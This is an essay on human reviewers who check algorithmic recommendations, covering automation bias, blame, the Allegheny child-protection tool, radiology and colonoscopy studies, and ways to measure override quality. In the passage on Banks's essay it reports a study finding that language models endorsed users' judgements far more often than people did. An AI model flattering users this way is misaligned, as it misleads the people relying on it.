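Reviewers also have to consider who will be blamed if a decision turns out badly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared their position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system is blamed when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

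One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors that the autopilot relied on, so it disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. They misunderstood the situation, one of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, which were real, but Elish argued that automation had contributed to them by eroding the pilots' skills. This is the irony Bainbridge described, and here the operator also takes the blame.

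Such blame increases F, the reviewer's loss from following a wrong recommendation, but this encourages overrides only if reviewers can tell which recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who has 50 seconds for each case and little information faces blame for any serious mistake but has no good way to avoid one. Blame also tends to follow rare disasters, while missed targets show up every month. An organisation that can blame the reviewer has less reason to pay for repairs to the system.

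In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) link these risks to how much a person can do. They use ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements. Under "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the machine's process or let it continue. Under "endpoint action", the machine prepares the case and the person makes one real choice at the end, such as which of a navigation system's suggested routes to take. Under "involved interaction", the person and the machine exchange questions and answers many times before reaching a result.

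Trivial monitoring makes it easy to name a responsible person, because someone either stopped the process or did not. But Chiodo and colleagues warn that people in this passive role may lack the courage to stop it, or may not believe they have the authority. In an involved interaction, the person has more influence and can see more of how the result came about, but responsibility is harder to assign afterwards. The researchers consider this trade-off unavoidable. If they are right, an organisation that insists on one clearly accountable person for every decision may favour trivial monitoring, where that person has the least influence.

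It was hard to tell who was responsible for denials at naviHealth, even though each role was clearly described. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the decision. Ross and Herman reported that the doctors deferred to the algorithm, while the company said the algorithm was a guide and did not determine coverage. If the company's description is accurate, the doctors were responsible for every wrong denial, but if the former employees are right, the doctors were at least partly a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame for the effects of a target that managers had set.

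### What reviewers should be accountable for

In the psychological research on this subject, accountability means expecting to have to justify one's decisions to someone else. Experiments suggest it can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are held accountable for.

An earlier experiment shows how people behave without any such pressure. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, described 80 students who performed a simulated flying task. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map never were. The aid failed to mention six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On another six occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The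 aid nevertheless raised the average number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

These students had no supervisor to fear and no form to fill in, so organisational pressure cannot explain their errors. They did not trust the aid blindly either, since they believed on average that about 18% of its recommendations were wrong, three times the true share. They could have identified the wrong ones by checking the instruments. The threshold formula starts from what a reviewer believes about a case, and many of these students apparently either never collected the evidence that would have changed their belief or did not give it enough weight.

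Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a similar simulated task. They told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance, and others the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Participants who had to answer for other parts of the task, such as their response times, showed no such improvement, which makes sense because having to justify their speed gave them no extra reason to check a gauge.

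The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling the pilots that they were accountable did not significantly change their performance, but those who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported results by whether participants saw themselves as accountable.

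The experiment did not control how accountable pilots felt, and the finding about their feelings comes from an analysis made afterwards. Conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. The instruction may also have had little effect because professional pilots already expect to answer for their flying. Either way, an organisation cannot assume that announcing a new responsibility will change how experienced staff work.

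A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock helps explain why the effects of accountability vary. They concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before deciding, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. It also helps if the audience cares more about accuracy and how people reach a decision than about any particular outcome. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. The case managers at naviHealth were highly accountable, but by their own account they knew which answer their supervisors preferred.

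More recent evidence is thin. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, found little research that applied accountability to automation, because most earlier studies had looked at how people deal with one another. One exception Wilkins cites is an experiment by Shah and Bliss (2017), in which accountability improved performance. A simulated flight also differs from a review job because the instruments show the right answer. A clerk deciding how much help an unemployed person needs can't check the answer that way, so the job centre would have to find out what became of the people it had classified before it could hold clerks accountable for accuracy.

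### Keeping overrides fair

Making overrides easy also has dangers. In the last row of the table above, a reviewer departs from any recommendation that seems more than 17% likely to be wrong, and so rejects many good ones. Reviewers may also override for bad reasons. AlgorithmWatch reports that Polish clerks sometimes adjusted a profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations. This may have corrected mistakes, but it also favoured people who knew what to ask for. Two people in the same circumstances could receive different help because they lived in different towns or spoke to different clerks. Managers at the German car plant similarly feared that operators would raise warning thresholds to save themselves work.

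The Polish ministry understandably wanted more uniform decisions, but applying a rule uniformly is fair only if the rule itself is fair. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the profiling system could lead to discrimination. The scoring treated women differently from men, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. Clerks who never overrode the software would have applied this disadvantage consistently across the country.

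One answer is to require reasons both for accepting and for rejecting a recommendation. If both take the same effort, the difference in effort disappears from the formula, and the threshold in the table's third row falls from 100% back to 83%. It falls no further because the reviewer still expects more blame for a mistaken override than for a mistaken acceptance. If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, a reviewer with 500 cases a day would spend more than four hours writing reasons. Many reviewers would probably paste in the same sentence every time. It may be better to require reasons both ways only in serious cases, and to ask for a fact from the file that would be hard to supply without reading it.

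Supervisors can reduce the remaining difference by examining acceptances as well as overrides. In the earlier example, they found one in five of the wrong acceptances, which made F equal to 2. If they sampled enough acceptances to find half of the wrong ones, F would rise to 5 and the threshold would fall to 10/15, or 67%. This would also fill a gap in Herrmann's list of practices, which includes examining rejections but not acceptances. The reviewer should preferably not know what the software recommended, since otherwise they may agree with it too.

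Organisations need different checks to guard against favouritism. They can compare how often reviewers override recommendations for different groups of people, and ask a second reviewer to confirm an override if the first has a personal interest in the case. Supervisors can use a difference between groups to decide which files to read, but it does not prove favouritism, because the software may make more mistakes about one group than another. Such comparisons also cannot show whether the overrides improve decisions.

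An insurer could also set targets for something other than agreement, such as how many of its staff's decisions survive an independent appeal. According to the federal records that Ross and Herman cite, insurers or independent reviewers eventually reversed most denials of skilled nursing care, so this measure would have given naviHealth's managers very different information from the length of stay. But many patients never appeal, so an insurer would also have to send a random sample of the denials that weren't appealed for independent review. Otherwise, its staff would score best by denying care to the people least likely to object.

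None of these rules would have covered the Polish clerks who changed an answer in the interview instead of the final profile. A job centre could also have recorded changes to the answers, but demanding a justification for each one would have given clerks a reason to leave real mistakes uncorrected. It could instead have recorded the changes without demanding reasons and looked for patterns. If clerks all over the country had kept changing the same answer, the ministry would have had reason to re-examine the question.

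## What reviewers know and whom they can ask

A reviewer who has enough time and nothing to fear from overriding the AI still needs grounds to do so. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for effective oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Knowledge of the system helps only up to a point, because a doctor may know that a tool misreads one scan in ten without knowing which ones. To find them, the doctor needs information the tool did not use, or the expertise to read the same information better.

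The operators at the car plant had such information because they could look inside the machines. A reviewer who sees only a score has much less information. What else reviewers can use depends on which records the organisation lets them open, what experience they have and which colleagues they can consult.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Call workers and their supervisors at the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to "screen in", which means sending a caseworker to investigate the family. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which combines hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest).

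The first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The call worker saw one score, the highest that either model gave to any child in the report. If the foster-care model scored a child 18 or higher, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could still decide against an investigation.

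Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries behind the tool had been wrongly returning zeros, so a family with several earlier reports could look like a family with none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but the fault let researchers study errors that they could not ethically have introduced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. They excluded calls on which the workers had no discretion, such as those about sexual abuse, which the county must by law investigate. This left 11,802 reports.

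| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |
| All reports displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports displayed as mandatory only because of an error | 57% |

Among reports with the same displayed score, workers investigated about twice as many of those whose score was too low, which suggests that they didn't follow the score blindly. The caseworkers' later decisions suggest that this was sensible. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

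De-Arteaga and her colleagues could not test what made this possible, but they suggest some reasons. The workers could still open the records from which the tool should have calculated its score, so they had the correct information even when the tool's data were wrong. They had also learnt to read those records before the tool existed. The tool displayed only a number, without listing the data behind it. A list might have helped workers spot the false zeros, or they might have trusted it and stopped opening the records.

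The workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They clearly tended to do so only among the highest displayed scores, and even there they investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. Not all of these investigations were mistakes, since a family with a correct score of 17 may still need one. Workers may also worry more about leaving a child in danger than about an unnecessary visit.

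The benchmark in this study is the score that the tool would have given without the fault. The results therefore show that workers recovered information the tool had lost, which is easier than improving on a tool that works properly. The workers also need not have recognised any particular score as wrong, since reading the file and paying little attention to the score would have produced much the same pattern. But the tool did affect their decisions. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but the reports it chose after the launch tended to have higher scores. Among reports with a correct score in the mandatory range, the share it investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

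### What the call workers knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, went to the hotline to see how the workers reached their decisions. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. During these observations, the screeners took 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and two supervisors made 14 decisions.

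The workers learned much of what they knew from phone calls. In one case, the tool seemed to give a high score because of a father's record, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the family, and the tool had no data about the visit. Workers also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other during a dispute. Each report can raise the score, even if the child is in no danger.

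A statistical model treats an old conviction as a sign of risk because convictions predict bad outcomes across many families. The screeners asked whether it mattered in the family they were assessing. One of them disregarded a parent's criminal history because the parent had kept a clean record for ten years and showed other signs of having started a new life. Judgements like this can be wrong, and Kawakami and her colleagues did not check what later happened to the children. Such histories might matter more than screeners believe.

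The workers knew far less about the tool. Most had been taught only the basics of running it, and the county deliberately told them little about the model because it worried they would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Experience in the Polish job centres suggests this concern was reasonable. But the workers then investigated the tool themselves, betting on what the next score would be and sometimes running a report with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

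Some of their conclusions were correct, such as that a history of earlier reports raises the score, but others were wrong. Several workers thought that including more people in a report raised the score. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators do raise it, but additional children lower it. One screener said that the allegations made no difference, then added new ones to a report and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the data, and some workers came to regard the tool as unreliable. A worker who misunderstands why a score is high may discount it for the wrong reason, so withholding information from reviewers also has drawbacks.

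### What the rules and supervisors permitted

The call screener recommends a decision and the supervisor makes it. If the score is 18 or more, a supervisor who decides against an investigation must override the tool and explain why in writing. The tool's designers hoped this would encourage reflection, but the workers found it tedious. An internal analytics team also held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. Some call screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own best judgement as a result.

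The written explanation was also supposed to let workers report mistaken scores. Some workers never received an answer, others were told why the score was right, and several gave up reporting mistakes. A supervisor may know about the father in jail, but the organisation won't learn from this if it reads the explanation only to defend the score.

The workers' main question also differed from the one the tool was built to answer. The tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The workers mostly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. Some found the longer view useful, while others thought it had no place in their job. If a supervisor overrides a score of 19 because nothing in the allegations points to immediate danger, the score may still be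 a good prediction. The county could decide which question supervisors should answer, but training them to read the score would not settle that.

This mismatch also makes it hard to say whether the workers or the algorithm decide better. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every high-risk report (a score of 15 or more). The county then told the researchers that some of their data was wrong and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations.

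| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Relying on the tool alone would have led to more investigations overall, which accounts for part of the larger difference. But the relative difference would also have been larger, with Black children investigated 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times when workers used the tool. The workers' ratio before the tool was similar, at 1.18, so they may have reduced the tool's disparity mainly by continuing to decide much as they always had.

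Whether a smaller difference is fairer depends on how many of the children needed an investigation. The researchers tried to measure accuracy, but that did not resolve the question. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate, even by the tool's own standard.

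A score can also correct errors in its users' judgement. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which access to an algorithmic tool reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. One possible explanation is that a low score gave workers information they lacked, which led them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

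### Three radiology departments

Call workers could at least look at the records behind a score, but radiologists often have to use software that gives an answer about an image without any reasons. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) studied three departments of a large American hospital that used such tools. One department used them to look for breast cancer, another to look for lung cancer, and the third to estimate the age of children's bones.

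In all three departments, the tool's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement. Because the tool gave no reasons, these differences made radiologists less certain without showing them what they might have missed. Only radiologists in the lung cancer department regularly took the results into account in their final judgement. They used what the researchers call "AI interrogation practices", trying to relate the tool's results to their own knowledge. If the tool marked a spot that a radiologist had passed over, the radiologist would go back to the scan and consider what might have caused the mark and whether that justified changing the diagnosis. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools contributed little to their decisions.

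Interrogating an output takes time, because the radiologist must re-examine part of the scan and weigh two competing readings. A hospital that buys a tool to speed up diagnosis may not have allowed for the extra time. The work may be worthwhile in a search for lung cancer, where a missed tumour can be fatal, but harder to justify for a routine estimate of bone age.

The three departments had different tasks and tools, so the study cannot show that the radiologists' practices alone made the difference. It also was not designed to measure whether the lung cancer department's diagnoses improved.

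### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Herrmann's eight practices include the common advice that reviewers should form their own view before they see the AI's, so that its answer does not influence how they read the evidence. Accounts differ on whether the hotline already works this way. According to Cheng and colleagues, call screeners made their recommendation before they ran the tool, whereas Kawakami and colleagues describe them as using the score to make it. Either way, supervisors could see the score.

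Riccardo Fogliato, who had worked on the study of the faulty scores, tested the advice with other colleagues in *Who Goes First?* (2022). They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in animals' X-rays with an AI tool's help. The radiologists either saw the tool's answer at the start or had to record a provisional answer before seeing it.

Those who answered first agreed with the tool less often, whether or not it was right, and found it less useful. They did not take longer. When they disagreed with the tool, they were less likely to want a second opinion from a colleague, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

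Agreeing less often is an improvement only if the reviewer rejects the right cases. Suppose a reviewer has to choose between two answers. The AI is right with probability r, and the reviewer follows it with probability a regardless of whether it is right. The reviewer's chance of being right is then

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who follows it in 95% of cases will be right in 86%. If deciding first lowers agreement to 85%, the reviewer's accuracy falls to 78%. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same change raises accuracy from 41% to 43%. Disagreeing more often, regardless of whether the AI is right, helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time, and few organisations would knowingly use such a system.

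*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that tested 48 physicians under such conditions. The physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

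Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Neely is right that the physicians did not reliably override the system. But the system's answers in the last block were all wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the physicians answered correctly in more than half of the cases. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw in this block. If a physician's own evidence was misleading, forming a view from it before seeing the AI's answer may have done harm, particularly if the AI then gave the same wrong answer. Some of the fall in accuracy may also have come from the confusing evidence rather than from trust in the system.

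The trial has other limits, which Neely acknowledges. It took place in a laboratory and tested a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and most AI systems do not fail so suddenly. With so few participants, chance might also explain part of the 13-point difference between the groups. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

In both studies, deciding first did not by itself help reviewers recognise wrong advice. It made people more independent in the veterinary study, but the result of the last block suggests that it did not in the trial, since more independence from a system that was always wrong should have led to more correct answers. An organisation therefore has little reason to require reviewers to decide first in every case. Doing so may still be useful where reviewers have good evidence of their own, as the call workers did, or where they would otherwise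 lose practice.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills that they no longer used. A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, suggests that this can also happen to doctors who use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, analysed records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

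After the introduction, the doctors used the AI for some examinations and worked without it for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. This share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors working without AI were missing adenomas in about six more patients per 100 than before. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

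The patients before and after the introduction of AI may not have been alike. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, and no comparison group of centres carried on without it over the same months. The workload also grew by 74%, from 795 recorded colonoscopies before the introduction to 1,382 after it, including 734 with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI before the introduction. Patients could have become healthier or doctors busier, but doctors who relied on the software could also have stopped searching as carefully in every examination.

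The doctors might have changed a habit rather than lost a skill, since three months is a short time to lose one built up over thousands of examinations. If they got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, they may have looked less actively when there was none, and could perhaps recover quickly. A hospital could correct a habit with reminders or regular sessions without AI, whereas lost skill would require retraining. Researchers would need to follow doctors for longer, including after they stopped using the software, to tell which had happened.

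Newcomers may never acquire the skill. De-Arteaga and her colleagues suspected that the call workers had coped with the faulty scores partly because they had learnt the job without scores. By the time Kawakami and her colleagues visited, only four of the nine call screeners were sure they had ever done the job without the tool. It isn't clear whether the others would have noticed as many wrong scores. Experience with the tool may not make up for this, since, according to *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians too struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

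A county could let new call workers assess reports without a score during their first months, then discuss their decisions with an experienced colleague. This would take time, and some of those decisions might be worse without the score. Training on old reports with known outcomes would be safer, but it can't reproduce a phone call with a frightened relative.

### Colleagues around the reviewer

Call workers could also draw on what their colleagues knew. The rules assigned one screener and one supervisor to each report, but in the open office workers overheard one another's cases and discussed scores that surprised them. One supervisor described discussing a score of 19 with colleagues when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. At the pump manufacturer, too, data analysts and technicians had to work out together what an outlier meant. Some organisations go further and make particular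 employees intermediaries between a system and the people who act on its output.

When the Dutch police introduced software that learns from past data to predict where and when crimes will happen, intelligence officers had to translate the predictions for police managers. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva observed this work for 31 months for *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022). At first the officers passed the predictions on as messengers. Later they interpreted them, adding explanations of why crime might rise in a certain area. Finally they became what the researchers call curators, who selected predictions and replaced some with their own judgement.

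The officers could not see how the algorithm reached its results any better than the managers could. Their influence grew because the managers needed an explanation and nobody else was there to give one. The officers' local knowledge may well have improved the predictions, but a manager could hardly tell which parts of the finished advice came from the software. If an area saw less crime than expected, it would be unclear whether the algorithm or the officer had been wrong. Better training for the managers would not have solved this problem, because the officers had already changed the advice before the managers saw it. The police would also have had to record what the officers changed and why.

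*Repairing Innovation* (Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, 2020) describes how Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch. This software estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors must treat quickly. Nurses from the rapid response team monitored the software and telephoned the emergency doctors about patients at high risk.

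These calls were awkward. A nurse who was often elsewhere in the building had to tell a busy doctor that a patient might have sepsis, using a score that neither could fully explain. The doctor was used to deciding from the patient's condition and had the authority to do so. The nurses learnt to read the patient's chart before calling, choose a good moment and present the warning in a way the doctor would listen to. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the software had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses had to mend them before anyone could use the software.

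Doctors could have ignored the nurses' phone calls even if the hospital had taught every emergency doctor how the model worked. The nurses conveyed warnings in a form that reviewers would consider. Their work is also a cost that a hospital can easily overlook when it calculates what a system will save. If a new manager thought the calls only involved reading out scores and gave them to someone without clinical experience, the hospital might keep the software but lose what made it usable. The study describes how the staff made the system work but does not establish how many patients benefited.

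In a more general account, *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the relationship between one person and a machine. Drawing on work by the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, Banks treats expertise as something people produce through their dealings with others and cannot carry unchanged from one workplace to another. If so, a training course cannot give reviewers all the ability they need.

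Banks discusses three kinds of relationship. One is between professionals who use AI, who may consult each other less because a precise score or a fluent answer can seem to leave nothing to ask. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that endorsed them. A doctor who gets used to such approval may find a colleague's criticism harder to take. But at the hotline, a surprising score could start a discussion. The score's opacity and the open office may both have contributed, so the effect of AI on consultation probably depends on how the organisation arranges the work.

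The relationship between users and developers matters because reviewers cannot fix some errors themselves. The call workers could override the displayed score case by case, but someone with access to the database queries had to repair the fault. Neely reports that the heart-sound trial's researchers suggest organisations monitor patterns across thousands of decisions, which resembles the supervision Herrmann recommends. A developer who did this would still need reviewers to explain the patterns. A sudden rise in overrides might come from a software fault, a new group of patients or a change in what doctors consider urgent.

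Banks's essay is theoretical and does not test whether stronger relationships improve decisions. They could also make decisions worse. Colleagues who sit close together can pass on a false belief about a tool as easily as a correct one, as the call workers' theories about large families suggest. A reviewer might also accept a friend's opinion as uncritically as the tool's score. Consultation is most useful when the other person has different information or training, as the analysts and technicians did, and can disagree without damaging their own position.

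The third relationship is with the people the decisions affect. Training can teach a call screener to ask good questions, but the answers have to come from someone who knows the family. The screeners learnt from callers and relatives that a father was absent, a relative was visiting or two parents were fighting over custody. If the county replaced these conversations with an online form to save time, its reviewers would have the same records as the tool and little else to correct it with.

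## Measuring judgement and whether it improves decisions

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure for an organisation to collect about its reviewers. On its own it is a poor measure of their judgement, because it counts good and bad overrides alike. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 applications in each of three benefit offices. In each office, 100 of these recommendations are wrong because the applicant is entitled to the money. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation pays the applicant.

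| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 108 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 | 5 | 74 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 | 45 | 34 |
| Errors that remain | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Hit rate | 45% | 5% | 74% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.6% | 5% | 3.8% |
| Sensitivity | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Offices A and B both have an override rate of 5%. Office A's reviewers accepted 55 wrong recommendations and overrode five right ones, leaving 60 errors. Office B's reviewers accepted 95 wrong recommendations and overrode 45 right ones, leaving 140 errors. Without any review there would have been 100, so Office B's reviewers added 40 errors. They were no better at finding wrong recommendations than someone who picked 50 files at random, who would find five on average because one recommendation in ten was wrong.

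If both kinds of error are equally serious, review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are correct. In Office A, 45 out of 50 overrides were correct, compared with only five in Office B.

### Sensitivity and willingness to override

Signal detection theory measures separately how well people can tell two things apart and how ready they are to act. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to reviewers who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones they override.

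The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence against the recommendation. Wrong recommendations produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer overrides when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and sensitivity is measured in standard deviations:

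sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Office A's sensitivity is −0.13 − (−2.54) = 2.41. Office B's is zero, because its reviewers were as likely to override a right recommendation as a wrong one. We would expect a zero if they weren't exercising judgement, but it doesn't prove that they weren't, because reviewers who study every file carefully will also score zero if the files are misleading.

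Offices A and C have the same sensitivity and make the same number of errors, but Office C's reviewers need less evidence before they override. They wrongly refuse 26 people and wrongly pay 34, while Office A wrongly refuses 55 and wrongly pays five. Which office does better depends on how much worse it is to refuse someone who is entitled than to pay someone who isn't. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point, that people can be equally accurate with two designs of an AI system but require different amounts of evidence, and that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement will not notice the difference.

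The distinction also helps an organisation choose a remedy. Targets, blame and one-sided paperwork mainly affect willingness to override, whereas better records, relevant experience and knowledgeable colleagues should mainly affect sensitivity. Time could affect both. If Office B's managers only encouraged their staff to override twice as often, the staff would on average correct 10 wrong recommendations and overturn 90 right ones, leaving 180 errors.

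Low sensitivity can have several causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides monitoring into three steps: the relevant information has to be available, the person has to notice it, and the person has to interpret it correctly. Office B might need access to employment records, fewer files per day or training in the benefit rules, and the managers could not tell which from its hit rate alone.

### Finding out which recommendations were wrong

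All these measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong. To find out, an organisation can seed errors by mixing cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. Anthropic did this when it inserted a dangerous command into its testers' sessions, and the database fault at the Allegheny hotline had a similar effect by accident.

An organisation needs to seed a fairly large number of errors to estimate precisely how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 18 of 40 seeded errors, the estimated hit rate is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60%. With 400 seeded errors and the same hit rate, it would run from about 40% to 50%. To measure false alarms as well, the organisation needs cases in which it knows that the recommendation is right. Somebody must also intercept the seeded cases before they affect a real person.

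Reviewers look better than they are when seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. Seeding too many errors has the same effect, because people who find an error every hour stay more alert than people who find one a month.

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. The sample needs to include accepted recommendations as well as overrides. If Office A re-examined only its overrides, it would find at most five mistakes and miss the 55 among its acceptances. A sample of 200 of its 950 acceptances would contain about 12 wrong ones, and the office could use that to estimate the total. If the two reviewers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but it may take a third person or a panel to decide which. They may also agree and both be wrong, particularly if the same person trained them.

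An outcome audit compares decisions with what happened later, such as whether a part failed or a biopsy found cancer. But the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. An employer doesn't learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a judge who detains a defendant doesn't learn whether that person would have come back to court. If judges release only the defendants who seem safest, good behaviour among those released is weak evidence of how the detained defendants would have behaved.

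Researchers can sometimes get round this when similar cases go to judges who differ in leniency, because some of the defendants a strict judge detains will resemble those a lenient judge releases. An organisation can also let a random sample of doubtful cases through if a mistake would do little harm. For other decisions, no later event would show which choice was right. Nothing that happened to an unemployed person in Poland, for example, could show conclusively which of three profiles had been correct. A blind review against written criteria may then be the best check available, though it measures consistency more than accuracy.

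*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, lists several things to evaluate: whether people detect and override erroneous outputs, whether they follow the oversight procedure, and how decisions turn out in the long term. Whether people follow the procedure is the easiest to measure, but all three offices in the example might have followed theirs perfectly. The EU's data protection supervisor applies a stricter test and considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

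### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied the outcomes of a very large number of overrides at 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). They encouraged their recruitment managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

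The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Retention matters to such firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Once a location introduced the test, its new workers stayed just over 25% longer.

Hoffman and his colleagues call an override an "exception". A manager makes one by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. On average, managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. In the researchers' model, managers make more exceptions if they know something the test missed, but also if they are biased or mistaken. The number of exceptions is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but the quality of the hires can help.

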